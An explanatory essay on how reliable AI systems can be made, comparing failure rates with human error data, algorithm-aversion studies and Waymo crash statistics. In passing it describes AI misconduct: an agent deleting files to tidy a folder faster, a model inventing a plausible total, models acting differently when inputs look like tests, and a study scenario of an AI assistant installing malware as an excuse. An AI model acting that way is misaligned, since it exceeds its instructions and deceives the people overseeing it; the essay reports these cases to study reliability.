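# How close to perfectly reliable AI behaviour can be made, and how that compares with people

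## How failures are counted, in machines and in people

The reliability of an AI system, like that of a pump or a pilot, is how often it does what it should under stated conditions. Developers train AI models to follow instructions, tell the truth and stay within certain limits. The residual failure rate is the fraction of cases in which a model still fails to do so after training and safeguards. No developer has brought this rate to zero, either for the language models behind chatbots or for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending e-mail or running code.

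How close an AI system's failure rate can get to zero is partly a technical question. Whether a given rate is good enough also depends on how often people use the system, how serious a failure is, and how often a person doing the same job would fail. Safety engineers have estimated human failure rates since the 1960s, first in the assembly of nuclear weapons and then in power stations, so that they could include people and equipment in the same calculation. Much of their method also applies to AI.

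### What counts as a failure

A competence failure is a failure of ability, such as when a model tries to total a column of expenses and gets the sum wrong. An alignment failure happens when the model could have acted as intended but did something else. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder without deleting anything might delete half the files because that is the quickest way to tidy it. The distinction matters because a more capable model will add better but will not necessarily leave the files alone. The two kinds of failure are also hard to tell apart from outside. A wrong total might come from an error in the addition, or the model might have skipped the receipts and made up a plausible figure.

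Researchers who study human error make a similar distinction. Kelly and Boring's training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), uses a classification by the psychologist James Reason. A person with the right plan may do the wrong thing (a slip) or forget to act (a lapse). In a mistake, the plan is wrong. Violations, the category most similar to alignment failures in AI, are deliberate breaches of the rules. They need not be malicious, since people also break rules because they think they know a better way.

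Developers use alignment training to make such failures rare. They start with a model that has learned to continue text from a vast body of writing, and that will continue a fraudulent letter as readily as a recipe. First they train it on example answers, adjusting its internal numbers to make similar answers more probable. In the next stage, called reinforcement, the model produces several answers to one request, human raters mark which they prefer, and developers adjust the model again to make answers of the preferred sort more likely. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often train a separate model to predict them, or have a model grade the answers against a list of written principles. All of this training changes the probabilities of different answers without giving the model a rule it cannot break, and it acts directly only on situations that came up in training.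 Behaviour elsewhere depends on how well the training generalises, so developers also run held-out evaluations, which are tests that do not resemble the training data.

That is where reliability and robustness come apart. An agent that correctly handles 999 of 1,000 requests reading "cancel my subscription" is reliable for requests in those words. If it stumbles when a customer writes "end my plan", it is not robust, because its reliability does not survive a change of conditions. The two phrases come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who score this kind of robustness as a ratio: the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. (They use "reliability" more broadly, as a heading that takes in robustness as well.)

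Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency, which an average success rate hides. Two agents can each succeed in 90 per cent of attempts, but a predictable one fails on the same tenth of the tasks every time, while an erratic one fails one attempt in ten on every task. To measure the difference, they run each task repeatedly, take its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. A user can learn which tasks to keep from the predictable agent, but the erratic agent is equally likely to fail on any task. They applied their full set of measures to 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

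### Nines, units and scale

Engineers count high reliability in nines. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. The notation makes these differences easier to see, because percentages near 100 look alike.

A rate also needs a unit. If an agent takes a wrong action once in 10,000 actions, its reliability is four nines per action. If a task needs 50 actions and any wrong one spoils it, the same agent spoils about one task in 200. An office that gives it 1,000 tasks a year should expect about five to be spoiled. All three figures describe the same agent, so an advertiser and a critic could each pick the one that suits them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, as Rabanser and colleagues report it, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Comparing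 that with a chatbot's error rate per answer requires first deciding how many answers correspond to an hour of flight.

The step from a rate to a number of incidents is one multiplication:

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

A model that fails once in a million uses, and is used a billion times a day, fails 1,000 times a day. A clerk with the same failure rate who handled 100 files a day would make one mistake in 10,000 working days, or roughly once in a 40-year career. The clerk and the model are equally reliable, but the model produces more failures each day because it does ten million times as much work.

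Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives an average, which can mislead in two ways. First, failures can be correlated. Copies of one model share the same internal numbers, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. An average of 1,000 failures a day might therefore mean 99 days with no failures and then a day with 100,000. Second, failures can cluster in particular situations. A system that fails once in a million uses overall might fail once in 100 uses in a kind of situation that makes up one use in 10,000. For someone who works only in that kind of situation, the system is 99% reliable ("two nines").

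Some failures are worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues compute risk in the classical way, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They keep risk out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would otherwise get a respectable score.

### What a clean test record establishes

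Failure rates are usually estimated by running many trials and counting the failures. A count of zero is hard to interpret, because passing 1,000 tests doesn't show that a system will never fail. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has so far had no complications. For them, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that the Canadian statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a given complication, surgeons can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is no higher than 3/n.

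The derivation of this "rule of three" is short. Let p be the true failure rate and let the trials be independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the p at which so clean a run would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test would have been more than 95 per cent.

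| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A thousand trials without a failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would still pass all of them 37 per cent of the time. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion trials.

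Both assumptions behind the rule are easy to break when the system is an AI model. A tester who runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 results, but if the ten runs of a prompt nearly always agree, the number of independent trials is closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3 per cent. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If users make different kinds of requests (a distribution shift), or if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, a test with no failures is little evidence of how reliable the model will be in use.

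Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, raise a separate objection: 3/n is an upper limit, and such caution can backfire when the figure is used in a forecast or a decision. A planner who multiplies it by the number of uses is treating a near-worst case as the expected one. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with what was already known about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. They think the prior should be an informed one, because supposedly neutral priors can disagree when the count is zero. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of about one in 1,000, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. For an AI model, an informed prior would draw on how its predecessors behaved and how well their test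 results held up in use. Where that record is thin, the rule of three is at least easy for anyone to check.

### Human error probabilities

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) defines human reliability analysis as the predictive study of human error, typically in safety-critical work such as running a nuclear power station. The field's best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories in the United States spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons, and later adapted the method to reactors. Other engineers got the data mainly from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft of the final 1983 edition.

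An analyst who uses THERP breaks a job into steps and looks up a human error probability for each, meaning the estimated chance that a person gets that one step wrong. The analyst then adjusts the figure for stress and experience, adjusts it again if failure at one step makes failure at the next more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. For experienced staff under ordinary conditions, Swain and Guttmann give estimates such as these:

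| Error in one step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a meter with a needle | 3 in 1,000 |
| Getting a simple calculation wrong | 1 in 100 |
| Skipping an item in a written procedure of up to ten items, ticking off each one | 1 in 1,000 |
| Skipping an item in a longer procedure with no boxes to tick | 1 in 100 |
| Forgetting a spoken instruction, when there was only one | 1 in 1,000 |
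| Forgetting any given one of five spoken instructions | 1 in 10 |
| Turning a control the wrong way | 5 in 10,000 |
| The same, where the control works against common habit | 5 in 100 |

A competent person performs a routine step with two or three nines of reliability. Kelly and Boring put average performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000, and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. They add that people are much less reliable than hardware usually is, and that regulators are tempted to push the human error rates lower, which Kelly and Boring call unrealistic.

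None of these figures is precise. The handbook's range for misreading a needle meter is from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Serious events at nuclear plants are rare, so analysts have often had to supplement the data with expert judgment, according to Boring. A later data report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, still lists expert judgment among its sources, along with plant records, simulators and laboratory experiments. The figures are most trustworthy for orders of magnitude and for comparing different ways of arranging the work.

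The entries that reflect worst on people concern rules they know and are able to follow. Swain and Guttmann estimate that maintenance workers fail to use an available written procedure 30 per cent of the time. They assume a 50 per cent failure rate for ticking off a checklist properly, one step at a time, and note that some colleagues thought this optimistic. At one plant, management made step-by-step procedures compulsory and threatened to dock the wages of workers who did not use them. Highly skilled technicians still only glanced at the procedures, and often had them open at the wrong page. This became less common only after the plant had the procedures rewritten to cut excess words. Figures like these are a better human benchmark for alignment failures than the rate at which people misread dials, and they are far higher.

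### Stress and haste

Every probability in the table is for a calm, trained operator, and Swain and Guttmann raise it for other levels of stress. Under moderately high stress, they double it for step-by-step work and multiply it by five for work that requires an operator to keep responding to a changing plant. They also double it under very low stress, because people with too little to do stop paying attention. Under extreme stress, they assume an error probability of 25 per cent whatever the task. For the control that works against habit, they put the chance that an operator turns it the wrong way under high stress at one in two.

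HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quicker method that also works by multiplication. The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. A condition that only partly applies gets a weight between 0 and 1:

error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × weight + 1], with one such bracket for each condition

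A familiar task that someone performs several times an hour has a basic error probability of 0.0004, or one in 2,500. Suppose the person is fairly rushed and fairly distracted, and each condition has a weight of one half. Shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11, which at half weight gives a factor of 6. Distraction has a maximum of 4, which gives a factor of 2.5. Together they raise the error probability fifteenfold to 0.006, or about one in 170, so reliability falls by more than one nine even though the person's skill hasn't changed.

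Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed the evidence for HEART's multipliers, which estimate how much each of 38 conditions increases errors. They searched some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable counts of errors. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because nothing had appeared to contradict the old value. Unfamiliarity with a task can multiply errors by about 17 and boredom by about 1.4. Errors are 2.4 times as likely at the worst hour of the day, around three in the morning, as at the best, around four in the afternoon. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on only a few studies. Williams devised HEART, so the review is not independent, and Bell and Williams are much less certain of how large the effects are than that they exist. Even so,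 people have no single failure rate, so anyone who compares a model with "a human" has to specify whether the human is rested, trained and unhurried.

### What a second person adds

Organisations can still be much more reliable than the people in them, because colleagues catch errors before they do harm. Human reliability analysts call this recovery. A few forms of it work every time. For example, if a machine will not start step five until step four is done, anyone who skips step four has to go back and do it. Most recovery depends on another person checking the work. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 20 per cent of errors without a written list and 10 per cent with one. The figure falls to 5 per cent when the check is a special request rather than routine, and to about 1 per cent when the checker takes their own measurements. They assume little or no recovery from people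 checking their own work.

So if an operator misreads a meter three times in 1,000, one ordinary checker with a checklist cuts the uncaught errors to three in 10,000, which adds one nine of reliability. Some managers worry that operators grow careless when they know someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann reply that the carelessness would have to outweigh everything the checker catches, which in this example would take a tenfold rise in errors. They know of no such case in the work they cover.

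It is tempting to go on adding checkers at one nine apiece. That would be right if their misses were independent, and they are not. A checker who believes that a colleague's work is sound expects to find nothing, and will often fail to see an error in plain view. THERP handles this with a scale of dependence. If p is the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working alone, the chance of missing one that the first has already missed is

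- (1 + 19p)/20 under low dependence,
- (1 + 6p)/7 under moderate dependence,
- (1 + p)/2 under high dependence.

With p at 10 per cent, these come to about 15, 23 and 55 per cent. Under high dependence the result cannot fall below one half, however good the second checker is. Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence for routine checks, round the figure to one half, and count no benefit from a third checker. With two checkers, about one meter reading in 6,700 is therefore wrong and uncaught, compared with one in 33,000 if the checkers were independent.

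An experiment in the handbook supports this. Experienced inspectors in an electronics plant found 45 per cent of the defects at the first inspection and about 15 per cent more at each of the next two. Later rounds were much less productive, and the inspectors found essentially nothing new after the sixth. If each inspection had independently caught 45 per cent of the remaining defects, six inspections would have found 97 per cent. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected less from staff on an ordinary shift.

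Across the industrial studies behind the handbook, inspectors caught between 30 and 90 per cent of defects. They did worst when defects were rare (1 per cent or below) and when the job consisted of passive watching. A person who approves the output of an AI model that is nearly always right works under both conditions, and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors as the model improves. Using a second copy of the model as the checker removes the boredom, but can make the check more dependent on the original work, because two copies have the same training and so tend to have the same blind spots. If the dependence is complete, the second copy misses every error that the first one missed.

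## The argument that AI is judged by a standard no employee meets

When an AI system fails, its defenders often answer that people fail too. A power-station operator who misreads three meters in 1,000 is a normal operator, and the station plans around the errors. As premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. People make mistakes at work, and they sometimes break rules that they know.
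2. Employers accept this. They train and supervise their staff, check important work, and aim for a tolerable failure rate instead of zero.
3. In many jobs, AI fails no more often than the people who do them now.
4. A failure is equally bad whoever commits it.
5. So anyone who demands near-perfect behaviour from AI is using the wrong bar. The right question is whether it fails less than a person would.

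Human error figures confirm the first premise, and the use of checklists and inspectors in ordinary industry confirms the second. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI fails no more often than people and whether its failures are equally bad. Defenders of AI often also claim that people ask more of machines out of prejudice.

### The best available human

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, turned the argument into a practical test in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 post on the blog One Useful Thing. The test is whether the best AI that someone can use, at a given place and time, would do a better job than the best person actually able to help. Many people, he writes, have nobody to help them. A new founder would be better off with an experienced co-founder than with a chatbot, but experienced co-founders are hard to find. Regular debriefings improve a team's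 performance by up to 25 per cent, according to a meta-analysis that Mollick cites, yet many teams hold them only after something has gone wrong. He therefore wrote instructions that let GPT-4, then a leading model, take a team through a debriefing.

The test sets the lowest bar where human help is scarcest, which is also where nobody is around to notice that the AI is wrong. Mollick himself had only hints that AI passed his test in entrepreneurship and coaching, and he thought the risk manageable there because a person still made the decisions. He did not think the models of 2023 could handle education, health care or mental health well or safely. The test also compares the usual quality of help, so a model could pass it and still do serious harm in rare cases.

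The computer scientist Boaz Barak includes that possibility in his version. In an online discussion he compared current models to employees who have a profile of skills that tests can measure, and a small probability of doing something completely crazy. An employer could get useful work out of such people under supervision, but would not fully trust them with sensitive infrastructure. By the same reasoning, Barak would let a model look for anomalies in a data centre as an extra layer of security, provided nobody relied on it to catch everything. He would also let it do AI research in a closed-off computing environment under human staff. He would consider it a completely different matter for a model to carry out large training runs with little or no supervision.

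Barak's comparison is fairer to AI than a demand for perfection, but it favours AI less than it first seems, because employers hold different staff to different standards. They tolerate more lapses from a trainee who drafts letters than from the person with the keys to the vault.

### How people judge machines that err

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they do better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used business students' application files to forecast how well the students had done. In the other two, they forecast where each US state ranked for departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. In most of the experiments, different participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, of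 human forecasts, of both or of neither. Each participant then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

The model was always the better bet, because human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 per cent more for the airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even so, this group bet on the model less often than participants who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the person. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among participants who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had.

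Participants also overestimated both the model and themselves. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The true averages were 6 and 2. Even in the groups that mostly bet against the model, participants thought it more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast, so a wish for perfect forecasts does not explain the result. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

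Some of this aversion may be a dislike of whatever is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 participants. In one story, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of those 30. In the other story, a person or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Half the participants read that people usually did the job, and half that algorithms did. They also read that the usual decision-maker had been in place for ten years, was standard across 85 per cent of the field, and was essential to the system. The table gives the share of participants who still recommended the person or algorithm that had made the errors.

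| Story | Usual decision-maker | Recommended the person who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

Participants still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious, but the gap shrank from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on a six-point scale in the admissions story, and from 0.7 to 0.2 in the other. Tariq and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, and their description of the usual decision-maker combines its history, popularity and importance, so the results don't show which of these mattered. If the result holds up, part of the double standard should fade as AI becomes the usual way to do a job.

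Moral judgements follow a different pattern from bets. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about an action by either a person or a machine. In one scenario an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert fails to reach a coastal town. Hidalgo reports in the Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that participants forgave machines less readily than people for accidents, especially those that injured someone. His team then modelled how wrong an action seemed to participants, based on how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Judgements of machines depended almost entirely on perceived harm, while judgements of people depended on perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention, so participants were fairly lenient towards a person who did great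 harm unintentionally.

People judge a human more harshly than a machine when they think the human meant to do wrong. Hidalgo (2021) writes in a World Economic Forum article that participants rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than the same bias in a machine. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants blamed an AI less than a person or a company for a decision that caused harm. Stuart and Kneer think people look past the AI for a human to blame. In experiments on driverless cars, participants have sometimes blamed the car more than a human driver and sometimes less.

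The claim that people are prejudiced against AI is about half right. They are harder on machines than on people for honest mistakes, but often easier on machines for what would be misconduct in a person. People will probably judge an employee who deletes a client's files to save time more harshly than one who deletes them by accident. If an AI agent deletes the files, Hidalgo's model predicts that people will judge it mainly by the loss.

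### When one AI's failure counts against the rest

People also generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news report about Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the error and half that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make such errors in Kentucky. The average was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology.

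Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike, and two of their results support this. The gap disappeared when participants read that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person, who made the final decision. If participants simply held algorithms to a higher standard, the information about contractors should not have mattered.

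Manoli and colleagues found something similar for deliberate misconduct. Their participants read about an office assistant that intentionally put malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant was an AI called Ezal, participants rated how immorally AIs in general would behave at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.5 when Ezal did nothing wrong. When Ezal was human, ratings of humans in general were about 4.1 in both versions. Even after the misconduct, participants thought better of AIs in general than of humans. They also judged the AI Ezal slightly less harshly than the human one. In an earlier experiment, which asked only about chatbot assistants and human personal assistants, blame spread from the individual to the group equally for AIs and humans.

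It is sometimes reasonable to judge "AI" as if it were a single employee. Two clerks in different offices have little in common, but a failure in one copy of a model is good evidence about the other copies. It is weaker evidence about a model from another company, so treating competing models as the same employee is a mistake.

### How reliable people are

Judging machines too harshly would matter less if people really were more reliable, and Alyssa Vance argued in 2022 that they are. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance starts from the US rate of about one road death per 100 million miles, and supposes that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile:

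100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10,000,000,000 decisions per death

That is ten nines of reliability (the post prints eleven). Vance compared it with text models from the AI safety group Redwood Research, which were about 99.997 per cent reliable, a failure rate roughly five orders of magnitude higher.

Vance applied the same method to conduct. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day. Vance assumed that the news reports one case a year of an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer, and that only one in ten such incidents is reported. That gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. The result depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate, but even if only one incident in 10,000 made the news, the rate would be one per 2.5 million customers, which is still very low.

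Ten nines is the share of driving decisions that don't lead to a death. It is compatible with the two or three nines that human reliability analysts give a competent person for getting a routine step right. Suppose a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and there is one death per ten billion decisions. Then only one wrong decision in ten million kills anyone. Three of the ten nines come from the driver's accuracy, and the other seven come from whatever happens between a wrong decision and a death.

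Readers who replied to Vance said that drivers correct most bad decisions with the next one, for example by steering back after drifting out of a lane, and slow down when they see something ahead that they don't understand. Engineers have also spent a century adapting roads and cars to human drivers. According to one reply, tests of joysticks in place of steering wheels found that drivers steered more precisely but crashed more, because it was too easy to give an extreme input by accident. Surgery was once much deadlier and became safer through better tools, procedures and training. Jobs that people could not do reliably either disappeared or were changed until people could do them reliably.

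Readers also disagreed about which drivers to compare driverless cars with. Vance's figure includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an alert driver does much better. One reader wanted driverless cars to match the alert driver. Another answered that if machines replaced all drivers, the right comparison would be the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. Mollick's test gives the same answer, since it compares AI with whoever would otherwise be doing the job.

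The most important objection for alignment is that Vance left out deliberate harm. In the post, Vance compares about 500 accidental gun deaths a year in the United States with some ten billion rounds of ammunition sold, but doesn't count suicides or murders. When a reader objected, Vance replied that intentional murder is more like misalignment than error. Murder therefore belongs in a comparison between people and misbehaving AI, even though Vance had good reason to leave it out of an estimate of competence.

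Airline pilots give a rough idea of what such a comparison would require. Vance cites a count of eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them uncertain, out of about a billion flights, or one in 125 million. By the rule of three, showing that an AI pilot was at least as unlikely to crash a plane deliberately would take some 375 million flights without such a crash. Yet the maintenance workers in Swain and Guttmann's handbook ignore written procedures 30 per cent of the time. People constantly break small rules but almost never do the worst thing they could. An AI model could easily follow small rules more reliably than people do, but this would be weak evidence about how it compares with them on catastrophic acts.

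No one can therefore test the premise that AI fails no more often than people without specifying a unit and a level of severity. Vance's figures also describe people together with their roads, colleagues and procedures. An AI that takes over a job inherits some of these protections, such as wide lanes, which give any driver more room for error, but others work only against the kinds of error that people make.

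### Reasons for a stricter bar

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Such safeguards work because human errors are fairly predictable. They cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and get worse with fatigue, and someone who can't answer a calculus question will often say so. Language models, according to Schneier and Sanders, make errors at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A company that uses a model for business advice therefore has to check for mistakes about basic concepts, such as what money is, as well as harder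 ones, such as profit margins.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like errors, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, or that engineers could invent new checks. For example, they could ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers, which no human colleague would put up with. Schneier and Sanders also admit that people share some of these oddities. Survey respondents, like models, change their answers when the wording changes, and many of the tricks that get models to break their rules also work on people. Their essay offers examples instead of measurements, and the models of early 2025 are now old. Testers can measure how scattered a model's errors are with the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use.

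Strange errors also mislead the people who judge AI. Lab experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people assume tasks that are hard for them are also hard for AI. They lower their estimate of its overall ability too much when it fails at something people find easy, and raise it too much when it succeeds at something people find hard. A stricter standard for AI is reasonable where existing safeguards would miss the error, but less reasonable as a reaction to how silly the error looks.

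Scale is a weaker reason than it appears for holding AI to a higher standard than employees. A model that fails 1,000 times a day may be doing the work of ten million clerks. That many clerks with the same failure rate would also make 1,000 mistakes a day between them, so replacing them with the model adds no failures. Scale does justify requiring a lower failure rate when cheap AI greatly increases the amount of work done, or when copies of the model all make the same mistake at the same time, as ten million clerks would not.

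Accountability is harder to replace, because an employee who breaks a rule can lose wages, a job or a licence, and a model cannot. This mainly shows that some person or company must answer for what the model does. A company cannot always pass the risk on to its users. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recounts that a German court in 2026 rejected Google's defence that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. A company that answers for every copy of a model has its own reasons to want a failure rate far below that of any one employee.

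### Reliable enough to be trusted

Barak worries most about how employers will use a model that nearly always behaves. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a 2025 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he writes that partial success in aligning AI worries him more than total failure. A model that failed often would stay under supervision. He fears an "uncanny valley" in which models are good enough for people to deploy them in sensitive work, and people discover the rare cases with very bad consequences only afterwards.

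Greater reliability can increase the danger if it leads an employer to relax its safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent does something harmful in one task in 1,000. Its employer checks its work and keeps it away from anything valuable, so each failure costs $100, or an average of 10 cents per task. A later model fails in one task in 100,000, so the employer stops checking and gives it control of the main customer database, where a failure costs $1 million. Failures are now a hundred times rarer, but their average cost has risen from 10 cents to $10 per task.

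Employers take the same risk when they promote a trusted employee, but they have long experience of how people behave with more power and little experience of how a new model does. Barak wants developers to reach "multiple 9's of reliability" in obedience and honesty, not "100% guarantees", before they deploy AI in work that requires such reliability. He is optimistic that they can, and compares the problem with cryptography, where lengthening a key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially.

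Nobody yet knows whether alignment works that way. If failure rates fell exponentially with resources, each further nine would take about the same additional resources as the last. Vance assumed something like this, calling each nine typically another unit of engineering effort. If doubling the resources only halved the failure rate, each nine would take ten times the total resources of the one before. Turning a model that people are tempted to trust into one that deserves trust would then take a great deal more work.

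## Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars and human drivers can be compared on a single measure, crashes per million miles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and it voluntarily discloses how many miles they drive. By this measure, its cars are much safer than human drivers. However, they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, a failure that hardly affects the crash rate.

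### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
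|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That is an improvement of a little over one nine, compared with a little under one nine for injury crashes. Injury crashes fell most at intersections, where there were 15 against an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions, which include other drivers running into a Waymo from behind, fell by only 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

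The human benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's analysts include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would look twice as high as theirs if the analysts counted human crashes instead of crashed vehicles.

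The next step corrects for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 reported crashes represent about 100 actual ones. The analysts apply this correction only to the "any reported injury" row. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

The last adjustment is for location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also differ between districts within a city. The analysts weight the human rate in each area by how much Waymo drives there. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the analysts cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

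### What the crash figures leave open

Waymo gives no separate rate for fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. By the rule of three, Waymo would need some 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than the US average of about one death per 100 million miles. Showing a 95 per cent reduction would take six billion miles without a death, or nearly 30 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June. These figures are rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. For now, the company cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

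Like Vance's figure, the benchmark includes impaired and inattentive drivers. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate such drivers' actual crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but the study does not show how much smaller it would be if Waymo were compared only with sober, attentive drivers.

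Most of these figures come from Waymo or its partners, and critics quoted in a Los Angeles Times report, summarised by Quartz, want more independent evaluation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has done some. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and scrapes that no reasonable person would report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

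The study still depends on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish, and no other company publishes its own. David Harkey, the institute's president, thinks the results show that the cars are safer on a limited scale, but he considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

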